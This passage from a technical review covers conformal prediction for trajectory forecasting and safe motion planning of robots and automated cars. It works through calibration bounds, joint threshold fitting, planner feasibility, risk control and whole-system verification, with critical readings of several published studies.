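With another sample, the engineer would have chosen a different r and quoted a different bound. The bound for each fixed r fails for 1% of samples, but not always the same ones, so if the engineer can choose between two values of r, the quoted bound may fail for up to 2% of samples. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that Lin and Bansal's study of reachable tubes makes this mistake of choosing r from the sample and then quoting the bound for a fixed r. Coppola and Mazo also criticised the study.

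Dividing β by the number of values r could have taken corrects for this. The bound rises to 2.9% if r could have taken any value, but only to about 2.1% if it had to come from a list of five values fixed in advance. An engineer who chooses r using the training data, or keeps the original 2-metre circle, needs no correction.

### Calibrating several thresholds together

An engineer who calibrates several thresholds separately and adds up the bounds, as in the earlier calculation for 17 separate programs, can divide the total miss rate unequally among the thresholds.

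Calafiore's 2026 paper shows that it matters how the total miss rate is divided among the forecast steps. In its example, a controller forecasts a system's output four steps ahead, using a separate error margin for each step and 120 calibration cases. It then applies the largest input that keeps the forecast plus the margin below a limit. Three divisions of the same 22% total gave different results. When the last step had the largest share, the average input was 0.349 and the output exceeded the limit in 1.7% of runs. When the first step had the largest share, these figures fell to 0.237 and 0.25%.

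Adding the bounds is cautious. The forecasts' true miss rate averaged about 6% for all three divisions, far below the certified 22%.

Lützow, Garatti and colleagues fit all the thresholds in one optimisation instead, a method described in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026). Split conformal prediction needs other data to settle the shape of the prediction set, but the new method uses the whole calibration set to choose both shape and size. Its main version works as follows:

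1. Train the predictor on separate data.
2. Choose a family of prediction sets with d adjustable parameters, and a convex cost to minimise, such as a measure of the set's size. For each calibration case, the parameter values that would include the recorded outcome must form a convex set.
3. Calculate the number of removal rounds, ρ. For an average guarantee, ρ = ⌊ε(N + 1)/d⌋ − 1. For a high-confidence guarantee, ρ is the largest number for which Φ(ε, d(ρ + 1) − 1, N) ≤ β.
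4. Find the parameters with the lowest cost whose sets include every calibration outcome.
5. Remove the support constraints. If there are fewer than d, use a fixed tie-breaking rule to remove other cases until d have gone. Solve the program again.
6. Repeat step 5 until there have been ρ rounds, and use the last solution.

The average miss rate is at most d(ρ + 1)/(N + 1). With d = 1, the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction. In Calafiore's four-step example, it would use d = 4. With the same 120 cases and one removal round, it would bound the miss rate at 10% with about 92% confidence, whereas adding separate bounds gives 22% at a similar confidence.

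Post-bloating is the same procedure with d = 17 and ρ = 0. A removal round would discard the lowest-scoring case of each manoeuvre. With the highway study's largest calibration set, one round removes 17 cases and gives a bound of 0.077% at 99% confidence. That is lower than the 0.109% that Calafiore's general formula gives after only ten discards. Because the removal rounds follow a fixed rule, their bound omits the large factor that Calafiore's formula includes for the choice of cases.

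The fixed rule can remove useful cases as well as odd ones. In the earlier lane-change example, the first round would discard the driver who squeezed into a small gap, but also the lowest-scoring case of a manoeuvre with only 20 calibration cases, even if that case was not odd. Discarding that case would raise the average chance of missing the manoeuvre from 4.8% to 9.5%.

Chen and colleagues considered conformal prediction more flexible than post-bloating because it lets the engineer choose the coverage level. Removal rounds also allow this choice with post-bloating, but only in steps of 17 cases. Chen and colleagues also considered post-bloating less sensitive to how the cases are distributed among manoeuvres. This is true of its overall bound, since an average miss rate of 1% requires 1,699 cases in total, however they are distributed. But only calibrating each manoeuvre separately guarantees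 the 1% rate for every manoeuvre.

### What joint calibration gains

Lützow and colleagues tested their method on simulated vehicles that turned left, turned right or went straight at an intersection. A simple model forecast each vehicle's position by extrapolating its speed and turning rate. They used 2,000 calibration cases to set a region around the forecast position, aiming for a miss rate of at most 5% with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. They repeated the calibration 500 times.

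For forecasts three seconds ahead, ellipses from the new method had an average area of 5.64. The comparison methods used part of the calibration data to estimate the ellipse's shape and the rest to set its size. An even split gave an average area of 6.82, and using only a quarter of the data to set the size gave 7.55. Every method met the 5% target in all 500 runs. Calibration took about 0.08 seconds with the new method and under 0.01 seconds with the others.

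Choosing a better shape made more difference than joint calibration. After three seconds, the forecast errors formed three clusters, so a single ellipse also had to cover the empty space between them. Three ellipses fitted to the clusters had a total area of 2.79 when half the data were used to fit their shape and half to set their size. Joint calibration reduced this only to 2.76.

Fitting three ellipses jointly is not a convex problem, so it needs another version of the method. That version penalises misses in the objective and then counts how many cases determined the solution. The proof requires a list of penalties fixed in advance, with β divided between them. In the experiments, Lützow and colleagues used a faster variant that adjusts the penalty as it runs. This variant took about half a minute to a minute, but they have no proven guarantee for it.

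The convex version becomes too conservative when a program has many parameters but few support constraints. For example, an ellipsoid in eight dimensions has 36 parameters, and on supply-chain data with eight outputs, the method covered an average of 99.2% of test cases against a 95% target. In four or more dimensions, using part of the data to fit the set's shape and the rest to fit its size gave smaller sets. Post-bloating avoids this problem as long as every manoeuvre occurs in the calibration data, because each of the 17 thresholds then has its own support constraint.

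### When one calibration serves many decisions

With 1,000 calibration cases and a 1% average target, the true miss rate usually lies between 0.48% and 1.7%. A manufacturer that calibrates once should therefore expect between 4,800 and 17,000 misses if its fleet makes a million predictions. More driving does not bring the miss rate closer to 1%, because every prediction uses the same thresholds.

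If each of 1,000 robots calibrated itself on its own independent data and made 1,000 predictions, the fleet would have close to 10,000 misses in total. The average guarantee suits an operator who cares only about the fleet as a whole. But about 46% of the robots would have a miss rate above 1%, which matters to the people working next to them.

Lützow and colleagues observed the same effect. When they aimed only for an average guarantee, 43% to 51% of split conformal calibrations fell short of the target coverage, compared with 17% to 31% for their own method, because its coverage was slightly above the target on average. They recommend the high-confidence form when the coverage of a particular calibration matters, as it does for a car with fixed thresholds.

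The high-confidence form requires independent cases, so the engineer may be able to use only one segment from each vehicle. With 3,000 vehicles from the highway data, the bound at 99% confidence is 0.93% for 17 separate thresholds. It falls to 0.39% if the engineer sorts the manoeuvres into five groups with one shift each, and to 0.15% with a single shift for all 17. Before calibrating, the engineer can use the training data to check how much sharing shifts enlarges the prediction sets.

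The table gives the minimum data for a 1% miss rate. High-confidence figures are for 99% confidence.

| Thresholds to set | Use of one calibration | Cases | Minimum data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Many decisions | Independent | 459, if there are no misses | Holdout test |
| One | One decision, or frequent recalibration | Exchangeable | 99 | Conformal prediction, average guarantee |
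| One | Many decisions | Independent | 459 | Either method, with r fixed in advance |
| 17, with a limit on the overall miss rate | One decision, or frequent recalibration | Exchangeable | 1,699 | Post-bloating, with removal rounds if data allow |
| 17, with a limit on the overall miss rate | Many decisions | Independent | About 2,800 | Post-bloating, with removal rounds if data allow |
| 17, with a limit for each manoeuvre | One decision, or frequent recalibration | Exchangeable | 99 for each manoeuvre | Separate conformal calibration |
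| 17, with a limit for each manoeuvre | Many decisions | Independent | 741 for each manoeuvre | Separate conformal calibration, high-confidence form |
| Any number | Many decisions | Related within groups, such as vehicles | As for independent cases, counting groups | One case from each group, then the method above |

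## Planning with the calibrated sets

Before passing the prediction sets to a planner, the engineer has to extend the guarantee to every person and every time step. Anyone near a robot crossing a room may do something unexpected at any of dozens of time steps, and a single wrong prediction can be enough to cause a collision.

### Covering every time step and every person

Suppose an engineer wants the chance of at least one miss over a forecast's T time steps to be at most ε. The simplest way is to calibrate each step separately with a target miss rate of ε/T, as in the earlier example of 17 separate thresholds. The sum of the per-step bounds, called the *union bound*, then limits the total miss rate to ε. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. For 20 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets a target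 of 0.25%, and a finite threshold requires at least 1/0.0025 − 1 = 399 calibration cases.

The alternative is to give each recorded trajectory a single score, its largest weighted error:

R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T·R_T).

Here Rₜ is the distance between the forecast and the true position at step t, and αₜ is a fixed positive weight. If calibration gives a threshold q, the prediction set at step t is a circle of radius q/αₜ centered on the forecast. A trajectory with R ≤ q stays inside the circle for each step. Each trajectory gives one score however many steps it has, so a target miss rate of 5% needs only 19 calibration trajectories.

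With 399 cases, separate calibration has to use the largest error recorded at each step, while the single score can ignore the 19 worst trajectories. The gap is wider for the high-confidence guarantee at 99% confidence, where the single score needs 90 cases and separate calibration needs 3,037 if the engineer also divides the 1% chance of failure among the steps. Fitting all 20 thresholds together as one random convex program takes about 630 cases.

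Calibrating each time step separately makes the prediction sets larger than necessary because misses tend to occur together. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is far from the forecast at many steps in a row, but the union bound counts each of those steps as a separate failure.

A single score can also cover several people. Lindemann and colleagues take the largest error among all the people in a scene, and *Who Moved My Distribution?* takes the largest over both people and time steps. Each case is then a whole scene. Crowd size matters because the largest of ten errors tends to exceed the largest of three, so a threshold calibrated on scenes with three pedestrians may be too small for a scene with ten.

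*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a system for steering robots through crowds, instead uses the square root of the sum of the squared errors. This is never smaller than any one person's error, so it is also a valid score, but it grows with the number of people. If nine people are each 0.2 metres from their forecasts, the score is 0.6 metres, and the robot has to leave that margin around each person.

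The highway study's bound covers one prediction for one vehicle. If the software makes a prediction for each of seven neighbouring vehicles every three seconds, it makes 49 predictions in 20 seconds. By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss could then be as high as 49 × 0.044%, or about 2.2%.

### Choosing the weights

Forecast errors grow with time, so weighting all time steps equally makes the early sets larger than necessary. If errors reach about 0.2 metres at the first step and 2 metres at the last, equal weights give a radius of about 2 metres at both. Weighting the first step's error 10 times as heavily as the last's gives radii of about 0.2 and 2 metres.

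Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series Using Linear Complementarity Programming*, choose the weights by optimisation. They split the calibration data in two, use one part to find the weights that give the smallest threshold, and then run ordinary conformal prediction on the other part with those weights fixed.

The weights solve this problem:

minimise the (1 − ε) quantile of R⁽¹⁾, …, R⁽ⁿ⁾, subject to α₁ + … + α_T = 1 and every αₜ ≥ 0,

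where R⁽ⁱ⁾ is the score of trajectory i. Without the condition on the sum, the optimiser could make every score zero by setting all the weights to zero. Standard solvers can't handle the problem in this form, because each score contains a maximum and the objective contains a quantile. Cleaveland and colleagues rewrite both:

1. An exact encoding of the maximum uses a yes-or-no variable for each trajectory and step, to mark which weighted error is the largest. This becomes slow with long forecasts and many trajectories.
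2. They drop those variables and require only that R⁽ⁱ⁾ be at least as large as each weighted error. Minimising the quantile pushes the scores down far enough that the optimal value stays the same, which they prove.
3. The quantile is itself the solution of a small linear program, which chooses q to minimise a weighted sum of the distances by which scores lie above and below it.
4. An optimisation problem can't easily have another one inside its objective, so they replace the inner program with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. Some of these say that of two non-negative quantities, at least one must be zero.

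Linear constraints combined with such either-or conditions form a *linear complementarity program*, which existing software can solve. In the pedestrian tests, the average time was 0.21 seconds, compared with 0.53 for the exact encoding.

Since the radius at step t is rₜ = q/αₜ and the weights add up to 1, q equals 1/(1/r₁ + … + 1/r_T). Minimising q therefore minimises the harmonic mean of the radii, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. This gives priority to shrinking the early circles, which suits a planner that carries out one step and then plans again. For a planner that has to commit to a long path, an objective based on total area may work better.

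Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on 1,291 trajectories from ORCA, a program that simulates pedestrians avoiding one another. The forecasts covered 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. They used 50 trajectories to set the weights, another 596 to set the threshold, and the rest for testing. With a 95% target, the circles contained the whole trajectory 95.6% of the time on average over 100 random splits of the data. Separate calibration gave 99.5% coverage, so its circles were much larger than necessary.

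The method also shrank the prediction regions for a fighter jet's altitude, but by less. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest this is because pedestrian errors have longer tails. Separate calibration uses the 99.75th percentile at each step, which is far above the 95th when a few errors are very large. Using more of the jet data to choose the weights made the regions slightly smaller but left fewer cases for calibration, so coverage varied more between trials.

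*Multi-Agent Path Finding Among Dynamic Uncontrollable Agents with Statistical Safety Guarantees* (2025) extends the method to scenes with several uncontrolled agents. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas choose the weights more simply in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024). They divide each error by the largest error for the same step in the training data, so all the calibration data remain available for the threshold.

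### Planning a path around the sets

At each time t, the planner of Lindemann and colleagues solves the following problem:

minimise J(x, u), subject to

- x_{τ+1} = f(x_τ, u_τ), so the path follows the vehicle's equations of motion;
- c(x_τ, Ŷ_τ) ≥ L·C_τ for each of the next H steps, so the path keeps clear of the prediction sets;
- limits on the controls u and the states x.

J is the cost of the path, such as its distance from the goal. Ŷ_τ is the forecast of everyone's positions at time τ, and C_τ is the calibrated radius. The function c is negative when the vehicle is too close to someone, and L limits how fast c can change as people move. For collision avoidance, c is the distance to the nearest person minus a required gap, and L is 1. The constraint then keeps the vehicle outside a circle around each forecast position, whose radius is C_τ plus the gap.

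For a mission of T steps, the safety theorem is

P(c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ 0 for every t from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − ε,

where Y_t is where people really are. It holds under these conditions:

- The calibration trajectories are independent and come from the same distribution as the people the vehicle will meet.
- The vehicle's movements do not change that distribution, so people must not react to it in ways that the calibration data lack.
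- The vehicle moves exactly as its equations predict.
- The optimisation problem has a solution at every step.

The proof uses only the forecasts one step ahead, because the vehicle replans after every step. Each time, it plans a next position outside the circle for that step. If the forecast error is no larger than the radius, the person is inside the circle, and the gap is at least as large as required. For each of the T forecasts, the error exceeds the radius with probability at most ε/T, so by the union bound, the probability that this happens at any point in the mission is at most ε. The circles for later steps help the vehicle avoid dead ends, but the guarantee does not depend on them.

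The theorem's guarantee holds on average, and only at the moments when the planner checks the distance. A planner that checks twice a second has no guarantee for the half-second between checks, in which a car at 10 m/s travels five metres. Shorter time steps or a larger required distance would help, although shorter steps also increase T.

Lindemann and colleagues first tested the planner on a simulated robot among three pedestrians whose motion was generated with ORCA. They used 2,000 scenes for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, with 20 steps and a total target failure rate of 5%. The calibrated circles contained all three pedestrians throughout the forecast in 498 of the 500 test scenes (99.6%), which again reflects how conservative the union bound is.

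They also compared replanning with following one fixed plan from start to finish. The fixed plan has to avoid the large circles for distant times, whereas with replanning the circles shrink as those times get closer. The average cost, which penalised high speeds, was 414 for the fixed plan and 367.1 with replanning, about 11% lower.

The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car crossing an intersection among four pedestrians. It used 1,000 trajectories for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. In each run, the car drove for 30 seconds and planned five seconds ahead, twice a second. It came too close to a pedestrian in one of the 100 runs, and 99.985% of the one-step forecasts were within their circles.

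That result is encouraging, but the planner in the simulation differed from the one in the theorem in three ways. A 30-second run has 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided the 5% among only 30, citing a shortage of data, so the union bound over 60 steps is 10%. They had enough data for all 60 steps, which need 1,199 cases, because they had 1,500. They also found that the radius for a given number of steps ahead varied little during the run, so they used the smallest value throughout, which is too small for some steps. Finally, the simulated car did not move exactly as the equations predicted, so they let the planner violate the distance constraint with a penalty.

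### When no safe plan exists

In a crowd, the circles can easily block every path. A longer planning horizon makes this more likely, because the later circles are larger, but a short horizon can lead the vehicle into a position with no way out. The problem often appears partway through a mission, when the circles from a new forecast cover the path the vehicle has already chosen. A planner is *recursively feasible* if having a solution at the start guarantees that it will have one at every later step.

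Theorems often assume that a solution exists at every step. *When Environments Shift* (2026) deals with changes in the surroundings but still makes this assumption.

Stamouli and colleagues prove recursive feasibility for missions with a fixed end time. Their planner always plans to the end of the mission, so its horizon shrinks as time passes. It also keeps its old prediction sets, and a planned position counts as safe if it is outside at least one of the sets issued so far for that moment.

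A small example shows why this works. Suppose a pedestrian walks along a line, and the first forecast puts the pedestrian between −2 and 2 metres at the end of the mission. The robot's goal, at 2.5 metres, is outside that range and therefore safe. Two steps later, a new forecast gives a range from −0.3 to 3.3 metres. A planner that uses only the latest forecast would find the goal unsafe and have no solution. But if both forecasts are correct, the pedestrian will be between −0.3 and 2 metres, so the goal is still safe.

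The proof requires all the sets to be correct together. Stamouli and colleagues therefore calculate one score for each trajectory, the largest normalised error over every combination of forecast time and target time. A 20-step mission has 210 combinations. If the robot had a complete plan at the start, the rest of that plan is still available one step later, because new sets can add safe positions but never remove them. The same argument applies at every later step.

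They compared this planner with the 2023 planner, using ORCA pedestrians and a 90% target. The new planner's sets contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, compared with 984 for the older planner's, so the new sets were less cautious even though they had to hold for all 210 combinations. In one simulated run, the older planner found the goal unsafe at the second step and had no solution, while the new planner found it safe at all the plotted times.

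The method has a weakness when a forecast is badly wrong. If a pedestrian changes direction and the new set no longer overlaps the old one, every position is outside at least one of them, so the constraint rules out nothing. If the sets don't overlap, a miss has occurred or will occur, so an engineer could have the robot check for this and switch to an emergency stop.

*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for a different problem, in which random disturbances affect the controlled system itself. The planner drops the first step of its old plan and adds a final step that keeps the system in a set designed to be safe. Such a set is rarely available in a crowd, because a robot that stops in a busy corridor can still be in someone's way.

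Another option is to demand less certainty about the distant future. In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) lower the confidence level steadily from the first step of a path to the last, which shrinks the later sets. They prove that the chance of any miss along a path is at most the sum of the miss probabilities allowed at each step. Even with 95% confidence at every step, this bound reaches 250% for a path of 50 steps, which guarantees nothing. The approach makes more sense for a robot that replans constantly, since it will recalculate the distant steps before reaching them.

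Guo and colleagues accept that sometimes no safe action exists, and count how often this happens. Their robot goes through these stages at each step:

1. Find a path with an optimiser that treats the prediction sets as penalties, so it always returns something.
2. Check whether the path stays outside every set. If it does, carry out the first control.
3. Otherwise, check a list of fallback manoeuvres, such as waiting, slowing down, or braking while turning, and choose among those that pass.
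4. If none passes, brake as hard as the acceleration limits allow, and record the step as uncertified unless braking itself passes the check.

Their theorem bounds the share of steps at which the robot is too close to someone. The bound is the sum of the target miss rate, a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, the share of steps at which the tracker lost someone, and the share at which no action was certified. With a 5% target, lost tracks at 1% of steps and no certified action at 3%, the bound is 9% plus the shrinking term. It applies to the average over a long run because the thresholds adjust as errors arrive, as a later section explains. The bound is known only after the run, but an operator can then see how much of it comes from steps with no certified action.

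### The highway study's planner

Chen and colleagues used a simple model of the controlled car, with its position, speed and heading as the state and its acceleration and turning rate as the controls. Every trajectory that the predictor accepts for a neighbouring car becomes a moving elliptical obstacle. With seven neighbours and 17 base trajectories, the controlled car can have 119 ellipses to avoid at each time step.

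For neighbour i, predicted trajectory j and time step k, the constraint is

((X_k − X_k^{ij})/(aᵢ + a))² + ((Y_k − Y_k^{ij})/(bᵢ + b))² + γ_k ≥ 1.

The controlled car's planned position is (X_k, Y_k), and the neighbour's predicted position is (X_k^{ij}, Y_k^{ij}). The controlled car's ellipse has half-length a and half-width b, and the neighbour's has half-length aᵢ and half-width bᵢ. Without the last term, the constraint keeps the centre of the controlled car outside an ellipse large enough to allow for both vehicles.

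The last term, γ_k, is a *slack variable*, which the optimiser can raise to relax the constraint. This adds a penalty of c_k·γ_k² to the plan's objective, where c_k is a weight that the engineer chooses. When γ_k is 0, the car has to stay outside all the ellipses. When γ_k is 1, the penalty is c_k and the car may be anywhere, including exactly where a neighbour is predicted to be.

Slack ensures that the optimiser can always return a plan, but it also allows the planned path to enter the prediction set. The bound on the predictor's miss rate still holds, but it no longer guarantees the car's safety.

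Squaring the slack makes this worse, because small intrusions then add almost no penalty. Suppose the combined half-width is 2 metres and the car passes 10 centimetres inside the edge of an ellipse. Then γ_k is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and the squared penalty is less than 1% of the penalty for complete overlap. The optimiser will tend to cut slightly into an ellipse whenever this improves the rest of the plan, even if a clear path exists. A penalty proportional to γ_k itself avoids this if the weight is high enough, because the optimiser then uses slack only when no plan without slack exists. An engineer can also make the ellipses slightly larger than necessary, and record every step with positive slack as having no guarantee.

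Chen and colleagues tested the planner in 1,000 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, 200 for each number of neighbours from three to seven. The controlled car had to change lanes and overtake. There were seven frontal or side collisions and 20 rear-end collisions, or about one collision for every 12 minutes of simulated driving.

The simulated drivers chose at random among the base trajectories the predictor had accepted for them, rejecting any that would hit another uncontrolled car. They considered the controlled car only when it was directly ahead, and then assumed it would hold its speed. In all other situations, the planner had to avoid collisions with the controlled car.

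The drivers chose from the predictor's own sets, so the predictor could not miss at the moment of choice. The trials therefore tested the planner and provided no evidence about the predictor's miss rate. Collisions still happened, so a low miss rate is not enough to prevent them.

Chen and colleagues inspected the collisions and found that in almost all of them, other cars had surrounded the controlled car and left it no safe option. They consider such situations unrealistic. The predictor allows more manoeuvres than real drivers would perform, and drivers who choose among these at random box the car in more often than people would.

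Chen and colleagues traced some of the frontal and side collisions to the planner's design. It tried to keep clear of the car directly behind, even though that car's driver is normally responsible for avoiding a rear-end collision. A controlled car with neighbours in front, behind and alongside then had nowhere to go. When the planner ignored the car behind, there were no frontal or side collisions. Chen and colleagues do not report how many rear-end collisions occurred with that setting.

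Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Real drivers might trap the car less often, but they might also do things that the predictor excludes and that never happened in these trials. The planner may also have contributed to the collisions, since a more cautious one might have avoided entering gaps that could close. Recording the slack before each collision would help separate these causes. If the slack was zero until the other cars closed in, the traffic created the trap, whereas positive slack while a clear path still existed would suggest a problem with the optimiser.

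### Bounding expected harm directly

A miss rate counts a pedestrian who is a centimetre outside the prediction set the same as one who is two metres outside. *Conformal risk control* instead bounds the average of a loss, a number that measures how bad the outcome is.

The engineer needs a loss that never exceeds some maximum B and never rises as the prediction set grows. Let λ be the size of the set and Lᵢ(λ) the loss for calibration case i. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

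(L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ) + B)/(N + 1) ≤ θ,

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most θ, if the cases are exchangeable. The formula treats the new case as if it had the worst possible loss. If the new loss were known, the engineer could choose the smallest λ that brings the average over all N + 1 cases down to θ. By exchangeability, the expected loss of the new case at that size would be at most θ. Replacing the unknown loss with B can only increase λ, which can only reduce the loss.

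If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction. In the earlier example of 19 pedestrian forecasts, the loss could instead be how far the pedestrian is outside the circle, capped at 1 metre, with a required average of at most 0.1 metres. The 19 losses may then add up to at most 1 metre, which gives a radius of 1.20 metres, compared with 1.34 metres for a 10% miss rate. But if the cap is 2 metres, the allowance for the new case uses up the whole limit, and the radius rises to the largest recorded error, 2.05 metres. With little data, the result depends heavily on the worst loss the engineer is willing to consider.

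An average loss can also be low even when rare outcomes are disastrous. An average excess of one centimetre may mean that everyone is a centimetre outside the circle, or that one person in 100 is a metre outside. In *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, Eom and Ersal (2026) therefore bound measures that give more weight to the worst outcomes. One is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), which at the level they chose is the average of the worst 10% of losses. Their method multiplies each calibration loss by a weight. For CVaR, the weight is 10 if the loss is among the worst 10% and 0 otherwise. They use a separate dataset to estimate which losses those are, so the guarantee depends partly on how good that estimate is.

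In the experiments, the loss is the forecast error minus the safety buffer, and its CVaR must not exceed zero, so the buffer is at least the average of the worst 10% of errors. A simulated vehicle had to avoid an obstacle moving straight towards it, with half a metre of bias added to the forecasts in each direction. Over 1,000 runs, the vehicle avoided the obstacle every time and broke the risk limit in 6.0% of runs. A planner that estimated the same risk from samples of the biased forecasts avoided the obstacle in 67.5% of runs and broke the limit in 52.9%. The new method also took half as long to compute each plan, because it calculates the buffers in advance.

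The comparison mainly shows the value of calibrating on real outcomes, since the other planner could not detect the bias. Ordinary conformal prediction, which Eom and Ersal did not include in the comparison, would also have detected it. They attribute the remaining 6.0% to their guarantee being an average over all obstacle trajectories, not a guarantee for each one. Their optimiser also treats the risk limit as a very large penalty, which leaves a gap similar to the one created by the highway planner's slack.

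Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, apply risk control to a *control barrier function*. This is a function h that is positive when the robot is safe, here the squared distance to a person minus the square of a 1-metre safety radius. At each moment, a filter makes the smallest change to the robot's intended control that satisfies

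(rate of change of h) + h ≥ margin.

The robot may approach a person, but more slowly as it gets closer. Suppose it is 2 metres away, so h = 3. With no margin, the distance may shrink by at most 0.75 metres per second. With a margin of 1, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and the robot must stop approaching at 1.41 metres instead of 1 metre. The filter also adds a small allowance for movement between time steps, which the 2023 planner lacks.

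The left side of the inequality depends on what the person does next, which the robot has to predict. Gonzales and colleagues define the loss as the amount by which the error in this quantity exceeds a margin λ, and use risk control to keep its average below α. They then need to turn a bound on an average into a bound on a probability. Markov's inequality does this, because a non-negative quantity with average α exceeds α/γ with probability at most γ. If the robot uses a margin of λ + α/γ, it stays safe over the next time step with probability at least 1 − γ. (A further term accounts for data that are not exchangeable.)

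The extra margin can be large. Gonzales and colleagues set α to 0.01 and aimed for 99% safety, so γ is 0.01 and the extra margin is 1, as in the example above. But the control step in their published algorithm uses only λ, without the extra margin that the theorem requires.

Tests of the filter covered head-on encounters with one person and crowds in which a model trained on real pedestrians controlled the people. One version of the filter used a fixed margin, and another used a neural network to adjust the margin at each step.

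| Filter | Collisions, one person | Reached goal, one person | Collisions, crowd | Reached goal, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction errors | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin gave by far the best compromise, but the robot using it still broke the safety constraint at some point in 53.2% of the crowd runs. The guarantee covers one time step, and a 1% chance of a violation at each of 80 steps could add up to a violation in as many as 80% of runs. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot did not quite reach 99%, and attribute this to errors in the network that adjusts the margin. The missing extra margin may be another reason.

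Risk control followed by Markov's inequality is a roundabout way to limit the probability of an unsafe step. Ordinary conformal prediction could calibrate the same error directly, with a threshold that the error exceeds in at most 1% of cases, without an extra margin. Risk control is more useful when the loss itself matters, for example if it reflects how fast the robot would be moving when it touched someone.

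## Verifying the whole system

Limiting how often the predictor misses does not limit how often the car crashes. In the highway study, simulated cars collided even though the drivers chose from the predictor's sets. A miss can also be harmless, as when a pedestrian turns unexpectedly 50 metres from the car.

A simple inequality connects the two rates:

P(collision) ≤ P(at least one miss during the drive) + P(collision without a miss).

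Calibration limits the first term, and the planning theorems make the second term zero under the conditions given earlier. When slack or an imperfect model of the vehicle breaks those conditions, the engineer has to test the predictor, planner and vehicle together.

### Counting failures in complete runs

The direct procedure treats the whole system as a black box:

1. Freeze every component, including the network, its thresholds, the planner's settings and the low-level controller.
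2. Choose a distribution of scenarios, which covers traffic, starting positions, people's behaviour and sensor noise.
3. Draw N scenarios independently and run the system in each.
4. Score each run by how far it stayed from breaking the safety rule. A negative score means that it broke the rule.
5. Count the negative scores and apply the holdout bound.

The highway study had 27 collisions in 1,000 simulated drives, which gives an upper bound on the collision rate of about 4.1% with 99% confidence. Counting only the seven frontal and side collisions lowers the bound to about 1.6%. Both bounds apply only to the study's simulated traffic. More runs would tighten them but would not make them apply to a real road.

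Each run counts as one case, so dependence between moments within a run doesn't matter. However, showing that a failure rate is low takes many runs. To show a failure rate of at most 0.01% with 99% confidence, the engineer needs 46,050 runs without a failure, or about 256 hours of driving at 20 seconds per run. After a change to the planner, the engineer has to start the count again because the old runs tested a different system.

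The bound assumes that N was fixed in advance, so it is invalid if an engineer checks it after every run and stops once it looks good. Lindemann and colleagues describe sequential tests that allow early stopping. The engineer chooses two failure rates, such as an acceptable 1% and an unacceptable 2%, and keeps testing until the results clearly favour one of them. If the true rate lies between the two, in the "indifference region", either verdict is tolerable.

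### Turning a rule into a score

Safety rules often combine distances with deadlines. Suppose that, for 20 seconds, a car must stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian, and that whenever the gap is below 10 metres, the car must slow to 3 m/s or less within two seconds. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules, and it comes with a recipe for scoring a run:

| Part of the rule | Score |
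|---|---|
| A quantity h must be at least zero | h |
| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | The larger of the two scores |
| Not A | The score of A with its sign reversed |
| Always A during a period | The lowest score of A in the period |
| Eventually A during a period | The highest score of A in the period |

"Whenever the gap is below 10 metres, slow down" means the same as "the gap is at least 10 metres, or the car slows down". With dₜ for the gap and vₜ for the speed, the score of a run is therefore the lowest value, over all times t from 0 to 20 seconds, of

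min( dₜ − 2, max( dₜ − 10, highest value of 3 − vₛ for s between t and t + 2 ) ).

If the gap never falls below 2.8 metres, the distance part is never lower than 0.8. Suppose the car's worst response comes when the gap is 6 metres, and its lowest speed in the next two seconds is 2.5 m/s. The speed part is then the larger of −4 and 0.5, so the whole run scores 0.5 and satisfies the rule. If the car had slowed only to 3.4 m/s, the run would have scored −0.4. Each run has to last 22 seconds because the car has two seconds to slow down after a close approach at the 20th second.

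The score compares metres with metres per second, so its size has no clear physical meaning, although its sign does. To make the size interpretable, an engineer can first divide each part by a suitable scale, such as the smallest difference in distance or speed that matters for safety.

### Bounding the score before and during a run

Conformal prediction can turn the scores of past test runs into a lower bound on the score of a new run. Lindemann and colleagues reverse the sign of each score and apply the usual algorithm. With 100 runs and a 5% target, the bound is the fifth-lowest score. If the bound is positive, they conclude that the system satisfies the rule with at least 95% probability.

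The average guarantee doesn't quite support that conclusion. If a system breaks the rule in 6% of runs, about 28% of such samples would contain four or fewer failures in 100 runs and still give a positive bound. The high-confidence form uses the lowest of the 100 scores. If the engineer approves the system only when that score is positive, a system with a failure rate above 5% has less than a 1% chance of approval.

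Unlike a count of failures, the score measures a safety margin. Lindemann and colleagues tested a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The pole had to stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the cart within 4.5 units of the centre for 228 time steps. They repeated the calibration 500 times for each of three sample sizes, from 100 to 500 runs. The bound held in 95.0% to 95.6% of the repeats, and its average value was 0.113. A run with that score keeps the pole within 0.087 radians, or about 5 degrees, of upright.

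The same approach can warn of trouble while the system is running. Software that checks a rule using only what has happened so far often returns "inconclusive", because the rest of the run could still satisfy or break the rule. Lindemann and colleagues add a trained forecaster and calibrate it in one of two ways. The direct method calculates a score from the forecast and calibrates the difference between that score and the true one. The other method puts a calibrated region around each forecast state and calculates the worst possible score within those regions.

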